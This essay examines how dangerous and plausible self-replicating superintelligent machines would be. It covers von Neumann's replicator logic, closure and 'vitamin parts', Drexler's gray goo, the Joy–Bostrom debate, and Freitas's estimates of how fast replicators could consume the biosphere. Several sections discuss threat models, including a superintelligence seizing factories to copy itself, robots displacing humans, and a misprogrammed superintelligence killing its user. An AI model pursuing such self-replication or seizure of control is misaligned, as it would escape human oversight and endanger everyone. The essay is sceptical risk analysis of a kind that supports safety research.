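# Self-Replicating Superintelligent Machines in the Natural Environment: How Dangerous and How Plausible

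## What the scenario is and where it came from

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, makes working copies of itself. Engineers have discussed such machines since the late 1940s, mostly as a cheap way to manufacture things. An older fear is that machines able to multiply might get out of control and displace biological life. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the standard survey of the subject, find this fear in print as early as the 1910s. In a later version, the machines are also superintelligent, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as having an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Bostrom and Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these dangers to a wide audience between 2000 and 2002.

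### A copying machine, a superior intellect and a release

The full scenario requires a machine that copies itself, an intellect far above ours, and a release into the open environment. Any of these can occur without the others. The earliest worked-out design for a self-copying machine, from the 1940s, has no understanding of what it is doing and works only in a stockroom. A superintelligence could run as a program in a data center with no means of manufacturing anything. A drone lost over a forest is a machine loose in the natural environment, but it can't copy itself and isn't superintelligent. Bacteria copy themselves outdoors with no intellect at all, and the runaway microscopic machines of popular imagination are hardly more intelligent than bacteria.

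The scenario can be no more likely than the least likely of its three parts. But multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake, because a superintelligence might work out how to build the replicator, or might release it. In that case, the chances of all three would rise together.

The kind of replicator also matters. Some proposals are for microscopic machines, about the size of a bacterium or smaller. Others are for large robots together with the mines, smelters and workshops they need to build more robots and workshops. A third kind of replicator is software. Programs that copy themselves first appeared in the 1960s and later multiplied as worms and viruses, as Freitas and Merkle recount. *From Idea to Reality* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the early designs, treats self-reproducing software separately from physical replicators because software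 avoids most of the difficulties of making things.

A free-living replicator is one that can copy itself outdoors using only the materials and energy it finds there. It has to be hardware, whether microscopic or large, because software such as a computer worm can only copy itself into memory that someone else has manufactured, connected and powered, and there is none in the wild. A superintelligence would presumably begin as software, so the intelligent version of the scenario needs a further step, in which a program gets control of machines that can make machines.

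### Von Neumann's scheme

An old objection holds that a machine cannot copy itself because it would need a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. *Theoretical Background*, by a 1980 NASA study group, lists this among the usual arguments against machine reproduction, along with the claim that machines can only make things simpler than themselves.

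John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped to design the first electronic computers, disposed of the objection in lectures he gave in 1948 and 1949. His imaginary machine sits in a stockroom full of loose parts. It has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a tape of instructions describes. It has a copier, which duplicates any tape, whatever the tape contains. And it has a controller, which switches the other two on in turn. Freitas and Merkle set the scheme out in symbols. Call the constructor A, the copier B and the controller C, and write f(A + B + C) for the tape that describes all three. The complete replicator is then

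(A + B + C) + f(A + B + C).

The controller first starts the copier, which makes a second f(A + B + C) tape. Next it starts the constructor, which reads the original tape as instructions, takes the parts it needs from the stockroom and assembles a new A + B + C. Finally, the machine attaches the new tape to the new body, completing a second replicator.

This works because the machine uses the tape twice, as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The copier does not interpret the tape, so the tape does not have to describe itself, which would lead to an endless regress. If the tape also describes another device, D, the machine builds D along with the copy and passes on the instructions for it, which makes the replicator a general-purpose factory. The offspring also inherit random changes to the tape, so, as Taylor and Dorin stress, von Neumann's machines could in principle evolve.

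Living cells turned out to work in much the same way. DNA is the tape, the ribosomes (with their supporting machinery) are the constructor, and the enzyme DNA polymerase is the copier. History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata* quotes von Neumann comparing the instructions to a gene in September 1948, some years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

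So a self-copying machine is logically possible, but nearly all of the physical work remained undone. Von Neumann put off the question of fuel and energy and died in 1957 without returning to it. Nobody built the machine, which Freitas and Merkle report might have needed hundreds of thousands or even millions of parts. The design assumed a stockroom of ready-made parts, perhaps eight types in all, including girders, switches and artificial muscles, which are not found in nature.

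### Closure

Engineers discuss this gap in terms of closure, the share of its own parts, materials, energy and control that a replicating system supplies for itself. Freitas and Merkle give the example of Ford's River Rouge works outside Detroit, begun in 1918. Iron ore, limestone and lumber arrived from Ford's own mines, quarries and mills, rubber came from his plantations in Brazil and coal from his fields in West Virginia and Kentucky, and finished cars left at the other end. Ford had come close to closure in materials and energy for making cars, but not in control, since people ran the plant. To replicate itself, the plant would also have had to produce its own furnaces, presses and hundred miles of internal railroad.

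Early studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure at 90 to 96 percent. Engineers came to call the missing items "vitamin parts," after vitamin C, which human bodies need but cannot make. Microchips head most lists, because producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. A robot factory that made everything except its chips might be a very good investment, but if left alone in a desert it would stop copying itself when it ran out of chips.

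A missing ingredient, such as a vitamin, confines a replicator only if its surroundings lack that ingredient too. People cannot make vitamin C, but they have spread over most of the planet because they can get it from fruit and vegetables that grow outdoors. A free-living replicator must constantly take in matter and energy from its surroundings, but it has to find them, refine them and direct the work without help from a supplier.

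### From artificial plants to gray goo

The mathematician Edward Moore made the first detailed proposal for such a machine in *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), an article for *Scientific American*, and he meant it as a business opportunity. He thought von Neumann's machine was useless except as a demonstration, and suggested one that would copy itself "from materials in nature." It would stand on the seashore and take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the water and silicon from the sand. A solar battery or a steam engine would turn sunlight into power. People would harvest the machines for their metal, as they harvest cotton. Moore expected the chemistry to be the hardest part. He guessed that the design would take five or ten years and $50 million to $75 million if a few easily made materials were enough, and decades and hundreds of millions of dollars if they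 weren't.

Moore judged any design chiefly by its doubling time, the time a population of replicators takes to double, and thought six months or a year would be a great success. He also saw that smaller machines could reproduce faster. The energy needed to build a machine grows with its mass, roughly the cube of its length, while the sunlight it catches grows with its area, the square of its length. The time needed to gather enough energy for a copy therefore grows in proportion to length, so a machine ten times as long needs about ten times as much time to reproduce. Moore pointed out that algae on a pond double in less than a week, while a sequoia may take centuries. This is one reason later worries settled on microscopic replicators.

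Starting from a single machine, thirty yearly doublings give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824 machines. Moore recognized that the plants could not multiply indefinitely, "for they would soon fill up the oceans and the continents." He called for international controls, expected ecologists to worry about competition with real plants for sunlight, and advised against letting the machines mutate. He discussed all of this very briefly, but his 1956 account already contained the essentials of the danger, which involve only multiplication and no intelligence. It also gave a first hint of a natural limit, since machines that failed to move apart would shade one another and choke.

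The physicist Freeman Dyson took up the idea in a 1970 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle excerpt at length. One of his thought experiments was a "rock-eater" for the desert, which would build itself mainly out of silicon and aluminum from ordinary rocks, draw moisture from the air and deliver electricity. The progeny of one machine could produce a hundred times the power output of the United States. Dyson was more guarded two years later. *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, his 1972 lecture (reprinted as Dyson 2002), calls self-reproducing machinery, "used unwisely," a "rapid road to ecological disaster." He was warning about misuse, not escape, since he assumed the programs would always remain under human control. He thought such machines belonged on the Moon, Mars and the asteroids, where they would not endanger the Earth's ecology.

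K. Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described replicators that were smaller and copied themselves faster than those in earlier proposals. Drexler, an engineer, proposed molecular assemblers, devices that would build objects by placing molecules one at a time. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, he imagined a replicator built around such assemblers that contains a billion atoms and places a million atoms per second. It would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, a little under seventeen minutes, about as long as a bacterium takes in good conditions. If one were placed in a bottle of suitable chemicals and every copy also built copies, the population would double 36 times in ten hours (36,000 seconds) and reach 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, compared with 36 copies if only the original did the building.

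The 68 billion replicators would together weigh only one to two milligrams, if their atoms are mostly carbon. Their total mass would reach a ton in less than a day and exceed the Earth's in less than two days. Drexler ended that same sentence with a condition, that the bottle of chemicals had not run dry long before.

The example means something quite different without that clause, because the doubling rule holds only while every replicator gets all the material and energy it can use. A bottle with a kilogram of usable chemicals would be empty after fifteen and a half hours, with half of the contents used in the last seventeen minutes. Someone has also filled the bottle with the right chemicals in advance, much as someone stocked von Neumann's stockroom. Outdoors, a replicator would have to find and process its own, and the doubling time would depend on how fast it could do that. Drexler's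 calculation cannot be used to estimate how far a population would grow if it were short of material or energy.

In a later chapter, Drexler moved the replicators from the bottle to the natural environment. He wrote that "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells might crowd out real plants, and that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" might spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days." He called this outcome gray goo, though the replicators need not be gray or gooey. He meant that they could outcompete living things yet be worth less than a single species of crabgrass. He gave no calculation for the "matter of days." Freitas (2000) made the first attempt at one in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, and preferred the term global ecophagy for the conversion of the living world into replicators.

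### How bad and how likely

Gray goo as Drexler described it would be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Some releases of self-replicating machines would be far less harmful. If Moore's machines got loose on a stretch of coast and doubled once a year, they would be a serious nuisance, but there would be a long warning time. A replicator that needed an ingredient found only in a few places might never spread beyond them.

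The open questions are therefore how bad a release would be and how likely one is. They need separate answers, because proof that gray goo would kill everybody would not show how likely a release is. The severity depends on how fast the replicators multiply outdoors, what they consume, and whether anything can stop them. The likelihood depends on whether anyone can build a free-living replicator, whether anyone would have a reason to, and whether it would then escape or be released on purpose.

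## What Bill Joy and Nick Bostrom argued in 2000 to 2002

Gray goo worried mostly specialists until April 2000, when *Wired* magazine mentioned it in a cover story. In that essay, *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could all produce things that multiply out of control, and that people should give up the most dangerous research. Replies began to arrive within hours, and *Wired* published a selection in *Rants & Raves* (2000). According to that selection, *The Times* of London reported that people were comparing the essay to Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about an atomic bomb.

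In the academic paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) ranked the ways humanity might end, including some of the same dangers. He cited Joy's essay and thanked Joy for discussions. Both men thought self-replicating machines could destroy the living world, but they disagreed about how it would probably happen and what to do about it.

### Where Joy got his ideas

Joy said his alarm began in the autumn of 1998, when he listened to the inventor Ray Kurzweil argue with the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar. Kurzweil thought that technology was improving at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that robots could never be conscious. Joy had regarded intelligent robots as science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor and came away thinking they might arrive soon. Searle's objection would not have reassured him much,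 since a robot could displace people without being conscious.

Kurzweil's next book quoted a long passage that troubled Joy before he knew who had written it. It was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Kaczynski argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions, because the machines decided better, until society became too complicated for humans to run. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide. His argument is about human dependence on machines and doesn't involve machines that copy themselves or escape.

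Joy quotes the robotics researcher Hans Moravec, who expected superior robots to displace humans in a completely free market, as placental mammals had displaced South America's marsupials. In Moravec's account, the sea covered the isthmus of Panama ten million years ago, and South America had its own marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. After the isthmus rose, placental mammals came in from the north. Their metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems were only slightly more effective, yet they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials in a few thousand years. Robot industries would likewise compete for matter, energy and space, pushing prices beyond what people could pay. Moravec thought governments might delay this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robot industries and using the proceeds to support people.

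Moravec's mechanism works through prices, so it does not require a release into the wild. The robots could buy their microchips. The analogy with placental mammals is much weaker as a model of a release, because those mammals could already feed and breed outdoors when they reached Panama, and nobody has shown that a robot can do this.

Two of Joy's early critics objected to the analogy on other grounds. In *Why the future needs Bill Joy* (2000), an almost line-by-line reply to the essay, the engineer Tihamer Toth-Fejel argued that Moravec treats people as fixed, when anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it could also use that understanding to improve their own. The journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote to Wired that one species sometimes beats another but never grows unchecked, because competition from something else always brings the winner into balance. That may be right,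 but the balance can come too late for the loser, as it did for the marsupials, which did not come back when something finally checked the placentals.

Joy took the idea of gray goo from Drexler. He had read *Engines of Creation* in the 1980s and found it mostly cheering, and physicists later persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon. Then in the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, was now practical. Joy reread Drexler and was dismayed at how much of the warning he had forgotten. He quoted Drexler's gray-goo passage and added that a simple laboratory accident could start such a disaster. He offered no calculation of his own, though Freitas's is dated the same month as Joy's essay.

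Hasslacher's news did not really support the conclusion that Joy drew from it. A circuit made of molecules is a better computer part, but it does not build anything, let alone copy itself. Joy argued that molecular electronics would lead to assemblers because it would become hugely profitable within the decade and draw investment into every other kind of nanotechnology. This forecast about investors does not show any progress in the engineering of assemblers.

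### Joy's premises

Joy's essay is partly a memoir and wanders a good deal, but the argument comes down to six premises.

1. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics can all produce things that copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but "one bot can become many."
2. These things would multiply in the physical world. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years, and he thought that runaway copying there was a nuisance which at worst disabled a machine or took down a network. Runaway copying of organisms or nanomachines could do substantial physical damage.
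3. Knowledge alone is enough to use the new technologies. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. An individual or a small group could use the new technologies without big facilities or unusual supplies.
4. Commerce drives the work. Governments developed the weapons of the twentieth century largely in military laboratories, while companies are developing these technologies for sale. Each advance is sensible taken singly, and together they add up to great power.
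5. Designers overrate their control over what they make. Joy's evidence was his own career, much of which he had spent trying and failing to make computers as reliable as he wanted.
6. Defences will come too late, or will be as dangerous as the things they are meant to stop.

He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, giving up the lines of research whose results are too dangerous.

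The first premise already holds for genetics, since bacteria and viruses multiply, but it is a forecast for robotics and nanotechnology. Nobody in 2000 had a robot or a nanomachine that could copy itself, and Toth-Fejel pointed out that half a century had passed since von Neumann described the logic of self-replication. He quoted George Friedman, research director of the Space Studies Institute, who had heard many times that self-replication was easy and wanted to know where all the self-replicating systems were. Robotics managers had told Friedman that it was too difficult, would take too long and was unnecessary for their missions. Toth-Fejel accepted that engineered microbes were a real, though temporary, vulnerability. Freeman Dyson, who had once imagined a rock-eating machine for the desert, similarly wrote in his letter to Wired that the real danger came from biotechnology, and that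 if anyone ever built a self-reproducing robot, it would use designs that biologists were discovering.

The third premise, that knowledge alone is enough, is also closer to true for biology than for nanotechnology. The historian George Dyson, Freeman's son, pointed out in Wired that anyone could already order DNA by telephone for about a dollar a base. Someone with a dangerous genetic design could therefore buy much of what they needed, and living cells would supply the rest. A file describing a gray-goo replicator would be useless to someone without an assembler. In von Neumann's terms, that person would have the tape but no constructor. Knowledge of the design would be enough only once assemblers existed and were common, so the premise depends on Joy's forecast that they would arrive soon.

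### What a replicator needs from its surroundings

John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, gave the most substantial reply to the second premise. Within weeks, in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million," as if every step after the first were trivial. They expanded the case a year later in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), arguing that nothing replicates on its own, because every replicator depends on an environment that supports it, and people can alter that environment.

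One of Brown and Duguid's examples was Thomas Malthus, the economist who feared around 1800 that population would outrun food. Malthus projected that population would double every 25 years, making it 256 times larger by 2000, while food would increase only ninefold. By their figures, world population grew about sixfold. Farming became far more productive, and people who moved to cities had smaller families. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but the doubling did not continue, just as Drexler's replicators stop doubling when the chemicals in their bottle run out.

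They also quoted Ralph Merkle, co-author of the standard survey of replicating machines, who observed that artificial replicators work in "carefully controlled artificial environments." A machine that could copy itself in a laboratory would still be far from able to do so in a forest. The first replicators would be fragile, and their makers could control them by controlling what the machines need.

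This is a good reason to doubt that gray goo would emerge by accident from early research. It is a weaker reason to doubt that someone could build a free-living replicator deliberately, because that person would be working to remove the dependence. Brown and Duguid also argued that a virus which kills its host too efficiently destroys its own means of reproduction. But a replicator could consume the biosphere before it starved. Whether this limit would protect the biosphere depends on how early it takes effect, and neither side had a figure for that.

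In a magazine interview the same year, *An Interview with Bill Joy*, Joy told Casey Walker that a self-copying robot would be almost like a wild species such as a rabbit, and that a released replicator would spread only until it reached some sort of limit. But rabbits can reproduce by eating grass, while a robot that needed refined metal and microchips would find very little in the wild to build copies from.

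### Brakes and bugs

Joy complained that society was entering the new century with "no plan, no control, no brakes." Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, told Wired that he more often wondered where the gas pedals were. Brown and Duguid made a similar reply using examples from history. In 1940 a physicist at Caltech predicted household uranium power and cars that ran on nuclear plants the size of a typewriter. As late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country had about 100. Technical problems, protests, regulation and competing interests had all held nuclear power back. Genetically modified food had met boycotts and lawsuits much faster, just when the companies behind it thought they faced no more obstacles.

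These cases are evidence against the fourth premise, that commerce will drive the technologies forward regardless of what people think. They are weaker evidence against the third. Consumers can boycott a seed company and regulators can refuse to license a reactor because both are large and visible. A boycott would not affect a small group working in private with cheap equipment. If Joy was right that small groups would eventually have the means, social resistance might delay the danger considerably without removing it.

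Joy and his critics drew different conclusions about the fifth premise from the unreliability of software. Joy inferred that engineers would lose control of what they built, while Jennifer Pournelle, an editor at the University of California, inferred that they would not manage to build it. She wrote to Wired that nobody had yet produced a word processor without bugs and that the latest attempts to land a probe safely on Mars had failed, so the technologies of Joy's apocalypse must be a very long way off. Both inferences are reasonable, and they are compatible, because poor engineering makes a working free-living replicator less likely but also makes any replicator that does work less likely to stay where its designers put it.

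Joy had taken his fears to Danny Hillis, the computer scientist whose judgment he trusted most on the subject. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. He was talking about Kurzweil's idea of humans merging with robots, where the answer makes some sense because people could accept or refuse each new implant. It doesn't apply to gray goo, because a population that doubled every few hours would leave people no time to adjust. In an earlier interview that Toth-Fejel quotes, Hillis compared a self-improving machine to a child, whose parents cannot know how it will turn out but can hope to influence it. This comparison also assumes that the machine would develop slowly enough for people to influence it.

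### The step from an intelligent robot to a robot species

Joy's essay mostly treats superior intelligence and runaway replication as separate dangers. Gray goo is mindless, and Kaczynski's decision-making machines do not copy themselves. Joy combined the two dangers in one sentence, writing that once an intelligent robot exists, "it is only a small step to a robot ..." meaning an intelligent robot that can make evolved copies of itself.

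Joy gave no argument that the step is small. The closest he came was a remark elsewhere in the essay that self-replication may be more fundamental than anyone had thought. He cited an article about a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that speeds up the formation of more of the same peptide. Toth-Fejel replied that this resembles crystallization. It needs a suitably prepared mixture and involves nothing like von Neumann's constructor. Like a machine in a well-stocked stockroom, the peptide relies on parts that are already supplied, though its parts are far simpler.

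Brown and Duguid had "even graver doubts" about the small step than about intelligent robots. They reported that a robotics conference at MIT in 2000 had asked experts to rate, from zero to five, the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings, and that the collective answer was zero. It is hard to give this answer much weight, because it rules out displacement at any time in the future, however distant.

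A better reason for doubt is closure, the ability of a machine to make all its own parts. Intelligence alone would not enable a robot to make a microchip in a desert, any more than it would a human engineer. If the robot already controlled the industry that makes its parts, the step might indeed be small, since it would mostly need to place orders and improve the design. Otherwise, it would first have to build or take over most of an industrial economy. Joy's claim is plausible for robots that control our factories, but much less so for a robot in the wild.

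### Bostrom's ranking

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four groups. The group he called "bangs" contains sudden disasters, accidental or deliberate, that would extinguish intelligent life originating on Earth. He ranked them roughly by how likely he thought each was to do so:

| Rank | Sudden extinction risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology |
| 2 | Nuclear holocaust |
| 3 | Shutdown of a computer simulation in which we live |
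| 4 | Badly programmed superintelligence |
| 5 | Genetically engineered biological agent |
| 6 | Accidental misuse of nanotechnology (gray goo) |

The next risks on Bostrom's list were something unforeseen, physics disasters, natural disease, asteroids and runaway warming. He offered the order as a basis for discussion and said he was not making firm assertions, so the gap between first and fourth place should not carry much weight.

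The first entry in Bostrom's list concerns robots the size of bacteria that copy themselves and feed on dirt or organic matter. They might eat the biosphere, poison it, burn it or block out the sunlight, and one malicious person could release them. Bostrom put this risk at the top for two main reasons. First, a destructive replicator seemed considerably easier to develop than an active shield, a worldwide defence that would detect and destroy it, so there would probably be a period when the weapon existed without the defence. Second, policing replicators during that period would be hard, because making them would require no rare isotopes or large, recognizable plants. He added that states with nanotechnology might fall into an arms race less stable than the nuclear one, with each side tempted to strike first.

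The comparison between attack and defence is persuasive, because an attacker needs only one design that works, while a shield has to cope with all of them. But a weapon can be much easier to make than its antidote and still be too hard for anyone to make. Bostrom wrote only that nanotechnology "in a mature form" will enable such replicators, citing Drexler, Merkle and Freitas. By specifying a "mature" form, he assumed that all the difficulties of living outdoors would be solved. His ranking depends on that assumption, and he gave no further support for it.

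Bostrom ranked accidental gray goo lower because engineers can take precautions against it. They could avoid self-replication or keep replicators in sealed environments. They could also make replicators depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, which would use the vitamin-part problem as a safety measure. Finally, they could design replicators so that almost any mutation would stop them from working.

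Bostrom worried about superintelligence more than its fourth place on his list suggests. The entry covers only cases in which a machine with mistaken goals kills everyone. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. Flawed superintelligence appears again in the group he called "shrieks," in which some advanced civilization survives but realizes only a narrow part of what was possible. He thought shrieks, too, had substantial probability.

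Bostrom's paper connects intelligence with replication in several places, mostly in passing. A human mind copied into a computer might improve itself until it could perfect nanotechnological designs. Machine minds could copy themselves almost instantly, given the resources, and so evolve much faster than people do. A superintelligence would also speed up progress in nanotechnology generally. He did not combine these ideas into a scenario of superintelligent replicators spreading outdoors. In a footnote he dismissed the popular story of a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability as extremely unlikely. He also warned that people overrate scenarios that make good stories, which would include a robot uprising.

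### Accident or malice

Joy feared abuse as well as accident. He often cited Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a grieving molecular biologist makes a disease for revenge. But when Walker interviewed him, he was less worried about a James Bond villain than about a normal business venture with an unforeseen and disastrous result, which police cannot easily prevent. Bostrom instead ranked malice first and accident sixth.

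Bostrom had the better case about machines. A free-living replicator would need a set of difficult abilities that a company making a product in a factory would have no obvious reason to include, and they are unlikely to all appear by mistake. Toth-Fejel had already argued in May 2000 that anyone who wanted gray goo would have to build it on purpose. He thought designers could easily control a replicator by storing its instructions outside it. Bostrom acknowledged that the difference between an accident and deliberate misuse might blur in practice. An army that wanted hardy replicators as weapons would already have built in the dangerous features, and could then release the replicators by mistake.

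Joy's worry is much better founded for living things than for machines, and Bostrom's own paper contains the best example. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal and half of the vaccinated ones. This was possible because the virus could already reproduce and spread, so their change only had to make it deadlier. The designers of a self-replicating machine would have to create those abilities themselves.

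### Odds and remedies

Neither man estimated the probability of a replicator disaster. Joy borrowed two general figures, the philosopher John Leslie's judgment that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent and Kurzweil's "better than even chance of making it through." Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, and said the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this a subjective opinion and set no date for the disaster. The 25 percent covers everything from nuclear war to hostile aliens, so it is a mistake to quote it as the probability of gray goo.

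Their remedies differ more sharply. Both thought that dangerous knowledge, once out, would be nearly impossible to contain. Joy concluded that people should not acquire it, but Bostrom thought someone would do so anyway, since no ban could be completely effective, and a single breach could be fatal. He proposed influencing the order in which technologies arrive so that defences come before weapons, which he called differential technological development. He thought that until a defence was ready, governments would have to restrict and monitor assemblers, and in the extreme case use force against a country that refused.

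Joy and Bostrom also disagreed about whether more technology could help. Joy thought that an active shield might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. In a later talk, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy on steering the future to lower-risk*, he still denied that more technology could solve the problem of managing technology. Bostrom wanted both the shield and early superintelligence, despite the dangers of superintelligence, because it could advise on policy and shorten the wait for defences. Kurzweil (2000) was closer to Bostrom on this point, holding that development was inevitable and calling for ethical guidelines and oversight.

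### Joy's dates

Joy thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years," which means by 2020. Toth-Fejel, who disagreed with him about much else, expected simple assemblers even sooner. Rich Gold, a manager at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, told Wired that nanotechnology was 30 to 50 years away, and Brown and Duguid thought useful systems were probably decades off. The sceptics were right that no assembler would exist by 2020, and molecular electronics had not made the fortunes that were supposed to pay for one.

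Joy's other date was 2030, for intelligent robots. He reasoned that computers would by then be about a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. That requires twenty doublings in thirty years, or one every eighteen months, the pace that chipmakers had come to expect under Moore's law. Jim Davies, then a graduate student working on intelligent systems, objected in *Letters to the Editor* that much AI research did not even use the full power of the computers of the day, and that the real bottleneck was understanding how intelligence works. Toth-Fejel added that nobody can program what they don't understand. Brown and Duguid argued that robots could not learn in any significant way and that computer science was hardly any closer to matching the abilities of a five-year-old.

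These objections look much weaker now. Machines learn from examples and converse fluently, largely because developers trained very large networks with enormous computing power, without first working out a theory of intelligence. Joy was closer to right in emphasizing computing power than his critics were in emphasizing understanding. His date for a robot with a capable body and mind is still a few years off. A robot that makes evolved copies of itself also depends on progress in manufacturing, which he hardly discussed.

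Machine intelligence has therefore advanced much further than molecular assembly. Bostrom had listed the order in which the two would arrive among the things needed to estimate the risk, and he hoped that superintelligence would come first. But he also expected a superintelligence to make nanotechnology advance much faster. If he was right, the twenty years in which nobody built an assembler are a poor guide to how long it would take with a superintelligence working on the problem.

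## How fast replicators could spread: the physical calculations

In the spring of 2000 Freitas tried to replace Drexler's "matter of days" with figures. He worked at Zyvex, a Texas company that hoped to build molecular assemblers, so he had a stake in the answer. He assumed a microscopic, free-living replicator that can eat any kind of living matter, and asked how quickly its descendants could convert the biosphere. He began with the fastest growth he could justify, then added obstacles one at a time.

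### Growth with no obstacles

The starting machine has about 70 million atoms and weighs 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, roughly as much as the smallest cell that could live on its own. It has a simple computer and two arms, each placing about a million atoms a second. Freitas estimated that it could copy itself in 100 seconds. Faster arms might cut this to one second, but he thought that was probably unachievable because they would run too hot and fail too often.

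By his estimate, living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg of carbon and weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg in all. His replicators consist mostly of diamond-like carbon, so he let their final mass reach 23 percent of the total, the share of living matter that is carbon. That comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg. With nothing in the way, their mass grows as

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ),

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time. The final mass is about 7 × 10³² times the starting mass, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 76. The conversion therefore takes 76 replication times, or 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

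The formula uses *e* on the assumption that every finished component of a half-built copy goes to work at once. If copies start work only when complete, the population doubles once per replication time, and the roughly 109 doublings needed take three hours. The conversion time depends much more on the replication time than on the size of the biosphere. With the original formula, halving the available carbon saves only about 70 seconds, while the conversion would take 21 hours at Drexler's replication time of 1,000 seconds and 76 days at one day per copy.

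### Distance, scarce elements and fuel

Replicators have to reach their food. Freitas assumed that they travel at about 10 meters per second, roughly the average wind speed and also close to the top speed of a powered flyer that small. From N evenly spaced release sites, covering the Earth takes at least

t = √(4πR²/N) / v,

where R is the Earth's radius and v is the speed. One site gives roughly 30 days, and a million sites give 40 minutes. Freitas concluded that distance would not prevent a very fast conversion if there were enough release sites. But an accident would normally happen in one place, and then the month is a serious limit. It is also a minimum, because no wind blows straight from one laboratory to every forest on Earth. Replicators in the middle of an eaten patch would have nothing left to eat, so only those near the edge could multiply, and the population would grow more slowly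 than the exponential formula predicts.

Scarce elements could slow replication further. Freitas compared the elements in published designs for diamond-like machine parts with those in the human body and the Earth's crust. He estimated the slowdown from each element by dividing the share a machine needs by the share in the richer source. Sulfur makes up as much as 7.98 percent of the designs but only 0.197 percent of the body, so gathering enough of it could slow copying up to 41-fold. That would stretch the replication time from 100 seconds to more than an hour, and the full conversion from two hours to about three and a half days. Fluorine could slow copying up to 26-fold, nitrogen up to 19-fold and phosphorus up to 13-fold, though Freitas expected designers to avoid most of these shortages by choosing other materials.

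Freitas worried about forests rather than mountains because living matter supplies fuel as well as carbon. By weight, rock has about a thousandth as much carbon and almost no usable energy. An average square meter of land carries about 10 kg of biomass holding 10⁸ joules, as much as ten days of good sunshine would deliver. Even so, the replicators might run out of fuel before they ran out of carbon, because diamond stores more chemical energy than the biomass it would come from. They would not run out of oxygen, since burning the entire biosphere would use only about half a percent of the oxygen in the air.

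Very slow replicators would face a different problem because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that natural regrowth could replace between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass each year. A population that consumed less than that would not reduce the world's biomass.

### The waste-heat limit

Freitas thought heat would limit replicators more than distance or chemistry. Following Drexler, he assumed that making one kilogram of replicators releases about 100 million joules. A kilogram of machines that copies itself every 100 seconds would therefore give off about a million watts, as much as a thousand electric heaters.

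The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more when its surface is hotter. Once the temperature has settled, the heat coming in equals the heat going out:

P_sun + P_rep = 4πR²εσT⁴.

Here P_sun is the sunlight that turns into heat, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and P_rep is the heat from the replicators. T is the surface temperature in kelvins, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), and ε is how well the surface radiates, with a maximum of 1. Freitas used 0.97 for ε. Without replicators, the formula gives 281 K, or 8°C, while the real average is about 15°C. The result is fairly close partly by luck, because the formula leaves out both the greenhouse effect, which warms the planet, and the reflection of sunlight, which cools it.

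The formula becomes a speed limit once someone chooses the highest temperature the replicators may cause. The last round of copying must then take at least

t_last = E_last / (4πR²εσT⁴ − P_sun),

where E_last is the heat released in that round. Freitas used 100 MJ for every kilogram of biomass, or 5 × 10²³ joules. A warming of 4°C, to 285 K, leaves room for about 10¹⁶ watts from the replicators. Dividing the one by the other gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, which is the "~20 months" in his abstract. He chose 4°C because he thought climatologists would notice that much warming immediately.

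The 20 months covers only the last doubling. Replicators at the heat ceiling can add only a fixed number of kilograms per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and all the doublings together take twice as long as the last one. If warming were held to 4°C throughout, replication would therefore take more than three years.

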